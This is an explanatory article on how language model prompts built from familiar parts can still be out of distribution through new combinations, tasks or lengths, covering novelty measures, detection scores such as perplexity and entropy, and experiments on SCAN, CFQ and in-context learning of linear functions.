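# Novel combinations, tasks and lengths in language model inputs made of familiar parts

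## What is new in an input whose parts are all familiar

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of documents until it is good at predicting what comes next in them. Users then type requests, called prompts. Developers can test the model on only a small sample of the prompts users will type. For the rest, they hope the model will generalise, meaning that what it learned from its training data will carry over to inputs outside that data.

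Researchers call an input out of distribution when it is unlikely to have come from some stated body of data. The usual examples, such as a rare language, garbled spelling or the jargon of a small trade, look odd at first sight. But a prompt made of familiar words on familiar topics can also be out of distribution if it requires a combination, a rule or a length that the data do not contain. Such prompts look ordinary, so developers who want software to flag them have few surface features to use.

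### One prompt and its variations

Suppose a prompt asks a model to sort six customer reviews of a dishwasher into positive and negative. The web has a huge number of product reviews and plenty of discussion about which are favourable, so nothing in the prompt should be new to a model trained on web text.

Suppose the user now wants the result as a wedding toast that turns each complaint about the dishwasher into advice for the couple. Reviews, toasts and marital advice are all common, but probably few documents, if any, combine them. This is compositional novelty, in which familiar parts appear in a combination that is missing from the data.

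Suppose the user leaves out the toast and changes the rule instead, asking for the label "maple" if a review mentions the price before it mentions a fault, and "birch" otherwise. The reviews are unchanged and the instruction is in plain English, but the input has task-level novelty because the data lack this mapping from review to answer. Now suppose the user keeps the original rule but pastes in four thousand reviews instead of six. Each review is as easy as before, but the whole input has length novelty, which means it contains more text, steps or nested parts than the examples of the same task in the data.

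Surface novelty, by contrast, lies in the words, language, style or topic, as when the six reviews arrive in Faroese. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), performance can degrade abruptly when text moves to a different language or to highly specialised jargon. A person can spot surface novelty by looking at the text alone, but seeing what is new about the maple rule requires knowing what the training examples required the model to do as well as what they looked like.

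Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed 449 papers and sorted the tests in them into six types, among them tests on new combinations, new tasks, new languages and new subject areas. They also set out formally how two bodies of data can differ. Write x for the input and y for the correct answer. The data then follow a joint distribution

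p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

and either factor can change. Faroese reviews change p(x), the kind of input that turns up, while the right answer for a given review stays the same. The maple rule changes p(y | x), since the same review now has a different right answer.

With prompting, the instruction is part of the input, so a change of rule does show up in x. Hupkes and colleagues note that words specifying the task turn a change in p(y | x) into a change in p(x), or into no change at all if the data already contained that wording. A detector that reads only the input could therefore pick up the change, but the evidence may be only a couple of dozen ordinary words next to six ordinary reviews.

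### New relative to what

Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Individual tokens are almost never new, but a sequence of tokens or the task it describes can be. Whether it is new depends on the reference distribution, the data against which someone judges it, so a claim that a prompt is out of distribution is incomplete unless it names that reference. The plain dishwasher prompt is familiar relative to web text, but new relative to a fine-tuning set (the narrower data that developers use for further training) made up of medical questions. It is also new for a safety monitor that has only been given transcripts of programming work.

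The reference can be completely known when the model is small. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a model from scratch on TinyStories, a set of GPT-4-generated stories that should contain no typing errors, and then puts one error into each of a chosen share of the words. The model has seen essentially no typos, so the researchers know what is new and how much of it there is. They built this toy setting because true out-of-distribution data are hard to define for models with massive pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

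Checking whether an input is new to a model is hard partly because the training data are so large. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) needed roughly 8,000 GPU-hours and 20 terabytes of storage to make the public training data of two small model families searchable. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. The training data of large models are also often not public, as Hupkes and colleagues noted in 2022. They used the label "assumed shift" for studies whose authors assume without checking that the test differs from the training data, sometimes because they cannot check.

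Even documents that researchers deliberately hold back for testing may not be new. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, searched the Pile, an open training corpus of 334 billion tokens, for passages from its own validation set. They cut each validation document to 1,000 tokens and found that 13.6% shared a run of 100 tokens with the training part and 2.4% appeared there in full. A model can therefore look robust because the test resembles its pretraining data, a danger that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also points out. A prompt that was new to one version of a model may also be routine for the next. The book notes that users adapt their prompts to a model's outputs, automated graders shape later training data, and fine-tuning changes the model that developers deploy next.

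### Most long texts are new

The simplest test of novelty is to search the reference data for the exact string. Merrill and colleagues searched the Pile for sequences from Reddit posts and scientific papers written after its collection date. The Pile already contained text from these kinds of sources, but it lacked about 5% of the two-token sequences, 98% of the ten-token sequences and 100% of the 100-token sequences. On average, the longest sequence ending at a given point in a document that also occurred in the Pile was 4.74 tokens long.

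Most sentences are new relative to the training data even when only their grammatical structure is compared. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?*, parsed text generated by several models and compared the sentence structures, with the words removed, to those in the training data. In text from Transformer-XL, a model trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, 83% of sentences had a structure found in no training sentence, compared with 82% of sentences that people had written for Wikipedia. For GPT-2, trained on 7.7 billion words of web text, the figures were 67% for the model and 65% for people. Automatic parsers make mistakes, especially on unusual sentences, so the researchers checked samples by hand and reported only the measures that held up.

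Most text contains new combinations of familiar parts, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than any corpus. A detector that flagged every new combination would flag nearly every input, including many prompts that models handle without trouble.

One response is to search for similar meaning instead of identical strings. Davydov and colleagues define the novelty of a text y against a corpus C as

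min over d in C of (1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d)))

where φ turns a text into an embedding, a vector of numbers that stands for its content, and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The score is the distance to the nearest document in the corpus. They illustrate the idea with a paraphrase: as a passage gets longer, its overlap in exact word sequences with the source falls to zero, while the similarity of meaning remains. In their measurements, on passages of 50 to 500 tokens, the models drew on training data over much longer stretches than exact matching had suggested.

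Scores for similarity of meaning also need a baseline. Even human text known to be absent from the corpus gave scores that varied with its length and subject, so the researchers divided each raw score by the typical score of comparable human writing. Semantic search could still easily understate the novelty of a prompt, which exact search overstates. This limit matters more for prompts than for the generated text the researchers studied. For example, a search by meaning would probably place the maple-and-birch request close to thousands of ordinary requests to classify reviews, because it is about the same things.

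### Scores, thresholds and errors

Practical detectors rarely search a corpus. They compute a score from a model and flag inputs whose score passes a threshold. The oldest and cheapest score for text is perplexity. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity(x) = exp( −(1/N) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A model that gave every token a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20 on that text, and higher values mean more surprising text.

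There is evidence that perplexity tracks how familiar the wording of a text is. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses OLMo 2, a model with public training data, and counts how often each run of six tokens in a test statement occurs in that data. The logarithm of the average count correlates strongly with the statement's perplexity, which the paper takes as support for using perplexity as a proxy for being out of distribution. But the counts only measure familiarity of wording, and an unusual request in common wording may not raise the perplexity. Averaging over tokens also dilutes any surprise. If 990 tokens of a prompt each have a probability of one in ten and the ten tokens that carry a strange instruction each have a probability of one in a thousand, the perplexity rises from 10 to only about 10.5.

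Having low probability is different from being out of distribution. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, give an example in which the training data follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the new data follow a much narrower bell curve, also around zero. On average, the new data have a higher probability density under the training distribution than the training data do, because they sit where the training curve is tallest. Zhang and Wischik show that the best test divides the input's likelihood under the other distribution by its likelihood under the training distribution. This requires a model of the other distribution, and nobody has a model of every combination missing from the web.

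The second standard score works on embeddings taken from a model's internal activations. Let z be the embedding of the input, μ the mean of the embeddings of the reference texts, and S their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction and together. The Mahalanobis distance is

D(x) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ) )

Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to differences in directions where the reference texts hardly vary. Many detectors use the squared distance, or measure the distance to each class mean and keep the smallest. A third group of scores uses output uncertainty, meaning how spread out the model's predicted probabilities are or how improbable its own answer is under them.

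To see how researchers grade such scores, suppose that five familiar prompts have perplexities of 8, 10, 12, 15 and 25, and four new ones have 9, 14, 20 and 30. If the detector flags every prompt above 18, it catches two of the four new prompts, a recall of 50%, and wrongly flags one of the five familiar ones, a false positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 13 raises recall to 75% and the false positive rate to 40%. The AUROC, which summarizes performance over all thresholds, is the chance that a random new prompt scores above a random familiar one. Here the new prompt scores higher in 13 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.65. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1.0.

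The rarer the target, the more false alarms a given false positive rate produces for each correct flag. Among 1,000 prompts of which ten deserve a flag, this detector at its threshold of 18 would be expected to catch five and raise 198 false alarms. Flags are most commonly used for abstention, where the system declines to answer or hands the case over to a person. In most settings, five correct handovers don't justify about 200 needless ones. Even a correct flag is of little use if the model would have answered well anyway.

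### New, wrong and detectable

Whether an input is new, whether the model will fail on it, and whether a detector can identify it are separate questions, but people often mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

A model can handle one aspect of novelty well and another less well. GPT-2 sometimes produces words that occur nowhere in its training data. McCoy and colleagues found that 96% of these words were well formed, compared with 99% of the new words in human text, but about 12% had meanings that were clearly or probably unsuitable for their context, compared with 0.3% for people.

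Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) report a much worse result in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They trained models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. One operation replaces each letter with the letter thirteen places later in the alphabet, and the other moves every letter one position to the left. Applying two operations in a row gives four possible combinations. Models trained on three of these got everything right on those three. On the fourth, which applies the positional shift twice, they wrote out the intermediate reasoning correctly but gave the right final answer in only 0.01% of cases. But the models quickly learned to handle unseen combinations when these made up about 0.015% of the data in a further round of training.

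Zhao and colleagues explain such failures by the distance between training and test data, and they prove a bound. With high probability,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2B · Δ + a sampling term

where B is the largest possible loss and Δ, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The bound limits how bad things can get when Δ is small. When Δ is 1, the middle term alone is twice the worst possible loss, and the formula permits any outcome from perfect to hopeless. So it cannot show that a model must fail on what is new, and their experiments have to carry that claim for the settings they tested.

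Detection methods can fail to flag an input that is entirely new. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that distance scores measure whether an input's internal features are unusual, and uncertainty scores measure how uncertain the model is among the answers it was trained to give. Neither measures where the input came from. The paper's evidence is from image classifiers. One that was trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks represented dogs much as it represented cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.537. The classifier had no correct label for dogs, but its training had not required the features that distinguish them from cats.

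## Commands and database questions in unseen combinations

Researchers can know exactly which combinations are new to a model if they generate all the data from a small set of rules, train the model on some of the data and test it on the rest. SCAN and CFQ are two such datasets. Models trained only on them fail on many new combinations of familiar words, but researchers can usually detect these combinations from the models' uncertainty about their answers.

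### "Jump" and "jump twice"

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) built SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English that a model has to translate into sequences of actions. The command "jump" becomes JUMP, "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, repeated four times. The commands use only 13 different words, and there are six possible actions.

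Researchers divide the commands into a training set and a test set, and call each division a split. In the "jump" split, the training set contains "jump" on its own, along with simple and longer commands for the other actions, such as "run" and "run twice". The test set contains the longer commands with "jump", such as "jump twice". The training set is the reference distribution, and relative to it the test commands have compositional novelty but no new words.

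Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and update an internal summary after each word. When they withheld a random fifth of all commands from training, their best network translated 99.8% of the withheld ones correctly. One of their networks got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the commands. On the "jump" split, the best accuracy was 1.2%, even though the researchers had repeated the bare command "jump" until it made up about a tenth of the training examples. Both tests consist of new combinations, so newness alone can't explain the difference. In the random test, the network had seen each word in many similar combinations during training, but in the "jump" test it had never seen "jump" combined with another word.

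The "turn left" split has the same design, but the best network got 90.3% of it right. Lake and Baroni's explanation is that the action for a left turn also occurs in the translations of commands such as "walk left", so the network had seen how it fits into longer sequences, whereas the action JUMP had only appeared alone. Even so, a typical run translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left".

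Lake and Baroni also compared the vectors that the network computed for whole commands. The nearest training command to "run twice" was "look twice", with a cosine similarity of 0.72. The nearest to "jump twice" was "walk and walk", at only 0.19. So the network's internal state reflected that "jump twice" was unusual, even though the network could not translate it.

### Measuring how new the combinations are

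Each SCAN split withholds something the researchers picked by hand. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020) points out that it is unclear which of these tests matter most, and that a model's performance varies significantly between them. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation.

In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) replaced the hand-picked tests with a measure of how much the combinations differ between training and test. They also built a more realistic dataset, the Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), from 443 rules, compared with 38 for their version of SCAN. CFQ has 239,357 English questions, mostly about films, people and companies. The task is semantic parsing, or translating ordinary language into a formal expression that a computer can execute, here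 a database query. Placeholders such as "M3" replace names, so a model never has to handle the name of an unfamiliar film or director.

In their terminology, atoms are the individual rules that generate an example, and compounds are the combinations of those rules. Let pₖ be the share of item k in the training set and qₖ its share in the test set. The overlap between the two sets is

C_α = Σₖ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α)

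and the divergence is 1 − C_α, which runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds.

Four questions illustrate how atom divergence and compound divergence can differ. The training set consists of "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test set consists of "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?". There are seven atoms: two question forms, two verbs and three names. Each makes up one seventh of both sets, so the overlap is 7 × 1/7 = 1 and the atom divergence is 0. For simplicity, this example counts only one kind of compound, the pairing of a question form with a verb. The training set pairs "who" with "direct" and "did" with "produce", while the test set has the other two pairings. Every term in the overlap sum is therefore zero, and the compound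 divergence is 1.

Because α is low for compounds, whether a compound occurs in training at all matters more than how often it occurs. Suppose one compound makes up 90% of training and 10% of the test, and a second makes up the rest of each. The divergence would be 0.40 with α at 0.5, but it is only about 0.15 with α at 0.1, because both compounds occur in training.

A maximum compound divergence split maximizes compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. These splits reach a compound divergence of about 0.7, calculated from many overlapping compounds of different sizes, which are weighted to limit double counting. Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of model on CFQ. All three scored above 97% on a random split, but their average accuracies on the maximum divergence splits ranged from 14.9% to 18.9%. Across many splits, compound divergence explained 81% to 88%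 of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length explained 11% to 22%.

The questions in the two halves of these splits look fairly similar to a reader. The most common error was leaving out a clause. For example, given "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", the best model wrote a query that ignored the word "female". That query is usable but answers a slightly different question, so a user could easily miss the error.

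### Detecting new combinations from the model's uncertainty

Lukovnikov, Däubener and Fischer (2021), in *Detecting Compositionally Out-of-Distribution Examples in Semantic Parsing*, asked whether a model's output uncertainty could reveal new combinations. They trained small recurrent networks and small transformers from scratch on SCAN and CFQ. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, relate all the words of an input to each other directly. They set aside 10% of the training examples as familiar test inputs and used the original test sets as the new ones. Neither the models nor the detectors were trained on any new combinations.

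The detector lets the model write its answer and then examines the probabilities behind each step. The main score is the average entropy

H = −(1/T) · Σᵢ Σ_y p(y | ŷ₁, …, ŷᵢ₋₁, x) · log p(y | ŷ₁, …, ŷᵢ₋₁, x)

where x is the input, ŷ is the answer the model wrote, T is its length, and y runs over every token the model could have written at step i. If the model is nearly certain of one action, that step contributes almost nothing. If it divides its probability evenly between six actions, the step contributes log 6, or about 1.8. A second score adds up the negative log-probabilities of the tokens in the answer, which tends to give longer answers higher scores.

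The table shows the accuracy of single models on the new inputs and how well average entropy separated new inputs from familiar ones. The last column is for a mixed ensemble, which averages the predictions of three transformers and three recurrent networks. All figures are percentages, so an AUROC of 50 is no better than guessing.

| Split | Accuracy, transformer | Accuracy, recurrent | AUROC, transformer | AUROC, recurrent | AUROC, mixed ensemble |
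|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN "jump" | 0.4 | 0.2 | 99.5 | 89.9 | 100 |
| SCAN "turn left" | 90.0 | 62.8 | 86.7 | 84.5 | 97.1 |
| SCAN length | 0.0 | 12.1 | 79.8 | 93.6 | 97.3 |
| SCAN maximum divergence | 1.7 | 20.9 | 88.1 | 91.0 | 99.5 |
| CFQ maximum divergence | 17.0 | 9.4 | 92.9 | 93.3 | 96.7 |

On the "jump" split, the transformer got almost everything wrong, but its entropy almost perfectly identified the inputs it could not handle. Lukovnikov and colleagues suspected that this might be too easy because "jump" appeared only in the first position in training, so the transformer might have been reacting to the word's new position. When they added examples with "jump" in every other position, detection got slightly worse. The false positive rate at a threshold that caught 90% of the new commands rose from 1.4% to 4.6%. The recurrent network's rate was 38.9%, so the word's position explains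 only a little of the transformer's advantage.

The length split trains models on commands that need up to 22 actions and tests them on commands that need 24 to 48. The transformer got no answers right on this split, and its entropy was the weakest signal in the table. Its answers tended to be too short. A transformer that encodes word positions differently was less prone to this and reached an AUROC of 86.0, still below the recurrent network's 93.6. Average entropy does not automatically grow with answer length, so the researchers concluded that answer length could not be the only reason for the gap. Length novelty is different for web-trained models, because nobody trained them on a single task with a sharp length cutoff.

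Monte Carlo dropout is one of two standard ways to improve such scores. It switches off random units in the network, runs the same input and answer through it several times and averages the probabilities. With five runs, the transformer's AUROC rose from 86.7 to 92.4 on "turn left" and from 88.1 to 92.8 on SCAN's maximum divergence splits. On the length split, dropout made both kinds of model worse at detection.

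An ensemble averages the predictions of several models trained from different random starting points. These models tend to agree where the training data determine the answer and are more likely to disagree elsewhere, which spreads out the average. An ensemble of five transformers raised the AUROC on the length split from 79.8 to 93.0. The mixed ensemble scored even higher on most splits because its two designs have different weaknesses, but the five transformers scored higher on "turn left", with an AUROC of 98.5.

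The mixed ensemble also raises far fewer false alarms. On SCAN's maximum divergence splits, a single transformer that catches 90% of the new commands wrongly flags 43.5% of the familiar ones, while the mixed ensemble flags 0.8%. If ten commands in 1,000 were new, the transformer would raise about 430 false alarms and the ensemble about eight.

### Correct alarms on correct answers

Lukovnikov and colleagues tested whether uncertainty separates new inputs from familiar ones, not whether it separates wrong answers from right ones. The distinction matters little on the "jump" split, because the models got nearly all the familiar commands right and nearly all the new ones wrong.

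On the "turn left" split, it makes a large difference whether a flag is treated as a sign of novelty or of error. If a single transformer receives 1,000 new commands from that split and the threshold is set to catch 90% of them, the detector flags 900. All 900 flags correctly mark new commands, but the model answers only about 100 of the 1,000 incorrectly, so at least 800 of the flags fall on correct answers. A system that refused to act on flagged commands would discard at least 800 good translations to avoid at most 100 bad ones. At the same threshold, the detector would also flag 40.8% of the familiar commands.

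Conversely, a parser may be unable to answer a question correctly, and its confidence is a poor guide to this. In *Identifying Domain Adjacent Instances for Semantic Parsers*, Ferguson, Christensen and colleagues (2018) describe a flight-booking system that can change a flight but has no way to represent a change of seat. A request for a new seat is on a familiar topic, and the system might change the flight instead. They removed some of the properties that a parser could express in each of eight subject areas, such as star ratings for restaurants, and included questions about those properties in the test. The parser's confidence identified these questions with an AUROC of only 57 to 74.

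Ferguson and colleagues used an older kind of parser, so their result is not directly comparable with the transformer's. But it probably matters that the seat request needs a part the parser lacks, while "jump twice" is a new combination of parts the transformer has. As Li and colleagues argued, uncertainty covers only the answers a model can give, so a parser may show very little uncertainty if one of its possible answers seems close enough.

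### Checking combinations against a list of parts

Entropy does not show which combination caused the trouble. Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022), in *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, looked for the cause in the training data. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on five semantic parsing datasets other than SCAN and CFQ. No program in the test sets appeared in training, yet the models still answered many of the questions correctly. The models also tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. In every dataset, at least three of the four had the same result on more than 93% of the questions.

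Their rule is that a question is hard if the correct program contains a small piece of structure that the model has never seen, or anything similar to it. They draw the program as a tree and list its local structures, which are connected groups of two to four neighbouring symbols. For a test program u, the score is

easiness(u) = min over s in u of ( max over t in the training programs of sim(s, t) )

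For each local structure, the rule finds the closest match in training, then takes the worst of these matches. Two structures count as similar if they differ in a single symbol and the two symbols have appeared in similar surroundings. In one of the paper's examples, "exists" and "most" have the same parents in the training programs but share only half of their children, so their similarity is the average of 100% and 50%, or 75%.

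With the best structure size for each dataset, the rule predicted which questions the models would get right with an AUROC between 78.4 and 93.3. Program length did not predict which ones they would get right. Bogin and colleagues also tested the rule by building splits that removed a structure and everything similar to it from training. On one synthetic dataset, average accuracy fell to 19.7%, compared with 94.6% on an ordinary split by program template. When they left half of the similar structures in the training set, accuracy rose to 92.6%.

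This is better evidence about failure than an entropy score, because the rule distinguished hard programs from easy ones even though every test program was new. But it can't detect failures in live use, because it examines the correct program, which nobody has when a user types a question. Running it on the model's own answer may not help much, since a model that fails to write the unseen structure may produce an answer with no sign of it. In one example, the correct program placed "exists" directly under "or", a pairing absent from training, and all four models went wrong at exactly that symbol.

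*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to images, without needing the correct answer. A cup and a basket both have a body and a handle, but arranged differently, so the method computes one score for the parts and another for their arrangement. For the first, a language model lists the visible parts of every known class, and an image-text model checks how well each part of the new picture matches its description. For the second, the method pairs points on those parts with points in stored pictures of the class and measures how well their positions line up. The final score is a weighted sum of the two.

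On generated pictures of objects with a part mounted in an impossible position, the method reached an AUROC of 94.2, compared with 76.3 for the best alternative tested. On real photographs, using classes with similar parts in different arrangements, it reached 75.4, compared with 70.0 for the best alternative. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs, it also accepted 66.7% of the new ones, so detecting new arrangements of real objects remains difficult.

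Both methods depend on a known inventory of parts. In Bogin and colleagues' datasets, every program is a tree of symbols defined by the formal language. Liu and colleagues start from a fixed list of classes and use positions in the picture to define the arrangement. An open-ended prompt has no fixed list of parts and no defined arrangement. In the previous section's request to turn dishwasher reviews into a wedding toast, the parts could be the individual words, or "review" and "toast", or the operation of turning a complaint into advice. How new a prompt seems depends on the size of the parts, because small enough parts are all familiar and large enough ones make almost every prompt new. A language model could propose a list of parts, as in the image method, but someone would still have to search the training data for each combination and know which missing combinations matter.

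### Results with pretrained models

Pretrained models later solved most of these test questions. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) report in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* that an earlier prompting method had reached 99.7% accuracy on SCAN with 14 translation examples in the prompt. The method breaks a command into steps. For "look around right thrice and walk twice", the model first translates "look right", then "look around right", then "look around right thrice" and "walk twice", with its earlier answers included in the prompt.

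CFQ was harder. Versions of the T5 model fine-tuned on the full training set averaged between 34.6% and 49.5% on the maximum divergence splits, so pretraining alone did not solve it. Drozdov and colleagues extended the step-by-step method and used Codex, an OpenAI model trained further on code. For each question, their system picks between 4 and 35 solved examples that together cover as many of the question's parts as possible. It chose from a pool of about 1% of the training data and averaged 95.0%. On a sample of 500 questions, the model scored 80.8% when given plain examples without the breakdown into steps. These figures are from 2022, and current models may well need less help.

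The combinations were absent from the CFQ training set, but they may not have been new to Codex. Both datasets had been public for years, so Codex may have seen the test questions in pretraining. Drozdov and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain the high accuracy, because plain prompting should have worked just as well if the model had memorised the answers. Their method also makes the model translate intermediate questions that it cannot have seen before.

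The paper's main experiments measure accuracy and do not test detection. Bogin and colleagues did use pretrained models, but they predicted failure from the correct programs rather than from the models' uncertainty. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the 2021 detection experiment with pretrained models, or whether detection would still work. A model that answers 95% of the new questions correctly may be as confident about them as it is about familiar ones, so its uncertainty would no longer distinguish the two. But the small transformer's uncertainty still separated many of the "turn left" commands from familiar ones when it was getting 90% of them right. Reproducing the strongest detectors would also take a lot of computation, since they average five or six separately trained models, and Lukovnikov and colleagues warn that this can be impractical for large transformers.

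## New functions taught by examples in the prompt

The small models in the previous section had one fixed task, such as translating commands into actions, and only the combinations were new. A prompt can also give a model a task it has never done, by showing a few inputs with their correct answers and then one more input to answer. In-context learning means performing a task from such examples, or from instructions, without changing the model's weights.

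To know exactly which tasks are new, researchers replace the language with numbers. They train a transformer from scratch on prompts of the form

x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xₙ, f(xₙ), xₙ₊₁

where the function f differs from prompt to prompt but always comes from a set that the researchers chose. The model has to predict f(xₙ₊₁). A function outside the set has task-level novelty relative to the training prompts, although the prompt that teaches it contains only ordinary numbers.

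### Learning linear functions

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues ran this experiment with linear functions in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). Each x is a list of 20 random numbers, and the function f(x) = w · x multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Every prompt has its own random list of weights, w. The transformer had 9.5 million parameters and was trained on 32 million functions.

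Garg and colleagues tested a transformer on linear functions with 20 weights that it had not seen in training. They scaled the squared error so that always answering zero would score 1. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function, can work out all 20 weights exactly from 20 examples.

Memory can't explain this, because even the best match among the 32 million training functions would have given an error of about 0.2. When Garg and colleagues used only 10,000 training functions, the best match would have given an error of about 0.5, but the transformer did almost as well as before. It had apparently learned a general method for fitting linear functions. Another transformer, trained on functions computed by small neural networks, could also learn linear functions from examples, but it needed more examples.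 Its error was 0.34 after 20 examples and 0.01 after 100.

The model had not been trained on the test functions in the main experiment, but they came from the same random process as the training functions.

### How many training functions are enough

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the length of that list. Each x had eight numbers, each prompt had up to 16 examples, and the answers contained some random noise. They compared each transformer with two ideal methods. The first considers only the training functions w⁽¹⁾, w⁽²⁾ and so on, and averages them according to how well they fit the examples so far. The share of function i in the average is proportional to

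exp( −(1/2σ²) · Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾ · xⱼ)² )

where yⱼ is the answer in example j and σ² is the variance of the noise. This method is the best possible one for the training functions, but it does poorly on functions unlike them. The second method is ridge regression, a version of least squares that allows for noise and is best when any random list of weights may turn up.

With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer behaved like the first method and did poorly on new functions. With more functions, it behaved more like ridge regression. The effect of further training on the same functions reversed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. Further training made the transformer less like ridge regression just below the threshold, but more like it above the threshold, even though the first method would have achieved a lower training loss there.

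These thresholds depend on the setup. For a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 functions. With 16 numbers in each x instead of eight, it rose to roughly 32,000, and with 32 numbers, to roughly 65,000. Raventós and colleagues also found that, below the threshold, training on more data from the same functions made performance on new functions worse.

### Functions from an untrained region

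The new functions in both experiments were scattered among the old ones, but Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) removed a whole region from training in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* They used linear functions of ten numbers and fixed the length of w at 1, so that every function is a point on a sphere. The training functions came from a cap around one pole. The researchers trained 12 transformers on caps with half-angles from 15° to 180° (the whole sphere), then tested them on functions at increasing distances from the pole.

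Transformers trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Those trained on larger caps had low error everywhere, even near the opposite pole. With noisy answers, the threshold was about 135°.

In ten dimensions, a cap of 120° covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, so these transformers had been trained on most kinds of linear function. However, the threshold stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where the cap covers only 75%. It also stayed there in transformers with two, three and ten layers.

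Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 models, varying both the number of training functions and the size of the cap. With too few functions, the transformers failed even on new functions inside the cap. With many functions from a small cap, they handled new functions inside the cap but not outside it. They did well everywhere only when trained on many functions from a large cap, so the number of training tasks is a poor measure of diversity if the tasks resemble each other.

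All of these functions are linear, including the ones near the opposite pole. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, tested functions of a different form. Half of their training prompts used straight lines and half used waves. The transformer learned new lines and new waves well from examples. But when the function was a weighted sum of a line and a wave, the transformer's predictions were erratic unless one of the two dominated.

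The frequency of a wave also affected the transformer's performance. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and frequencies below 0.01 or above 5 were so rare that Yadlowsky and colleagues expected only about 100 of them among a billion training functions. The transformer handled moderately rare frequencies but failed at the extreme ones. Goddard and colleagues suggest that their own results may be more favourable because their tests keep the form of the function the same and only move its weights to a new region.

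### What a detector can see

None of these four papers tests a detector, but the design used by Goddard and colleagues makes it possible to calculate what one could see. Suppose the answers contain no noise. The ten numbers in each x follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. The answer y = w · x then also follows a bell curve with mean 0, and its variance is

w₁² + w₂² + … + w₁₀² = 1

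because every w has length 1. So a single x or a single y has exactly the same distribution whether the function is familiar or new. A detector that scores one value at a time will produce the same distribution of scores for both groups, so its AUROC is 0.5.

Reading more values doesn't help a detector that ignores which answer goes with which x. The answers in a prompt are independent of each other, so a detector could read all 50 and still do no better than guessing. Adding up the separate log-probabilities of all the x and y values also gives 0.5. That sum depends only on the size of the answers and the length of each x, and neither changes when rotating the sphere turns one function into another.

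Only the pairing of x with y contains information about the function. A detector can use it by scoring each answer given everything that came before:

p(y₁, …, yₙ | x₁, …, xₙ) = Πⱼ p(yⱼ | x₁, y₁, …, xⱼ₋₁, yⱼ₋₁, xⱼ)

As examples of a familiar function accumulate, the model's predictions improve and the later factors rise, but if the model can't learn a new function, its errors stay high and the later factors stay low.

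We can work through a smaller case by hand. Let each x be a pair of numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal chance. Training covered two functions, one that returns the first number and one that returns its negative. The new function returns the second number. All three return +1 half the time. The learner uses the weighting formula from Raventós and colleagues with σ² = 0.25, and the table shows its squared error on each answer, rounded to a whole number.

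| Example | x | Familiar function: y | Error | New function: y | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1, +1 | +1 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | +1, −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | −1, −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1, +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 4 |

Both prompts have the same x values, and both have two answers of +1 and two of −1. Before the first example, the predictions of the two known functions cancel out, so the learner predicts 0, which gives an error of 1. In the familiar prompt, the first answer shows which function is in use, and the later errors are 0. In the new prompt, the first answer fits "return the first number", but the second contradicts it. The learner goes back to predicting 0, and its errors on the third and fourth answers repeat those on the first two. The errors add up to 1 for the familiar prompt and 10 for the new one.

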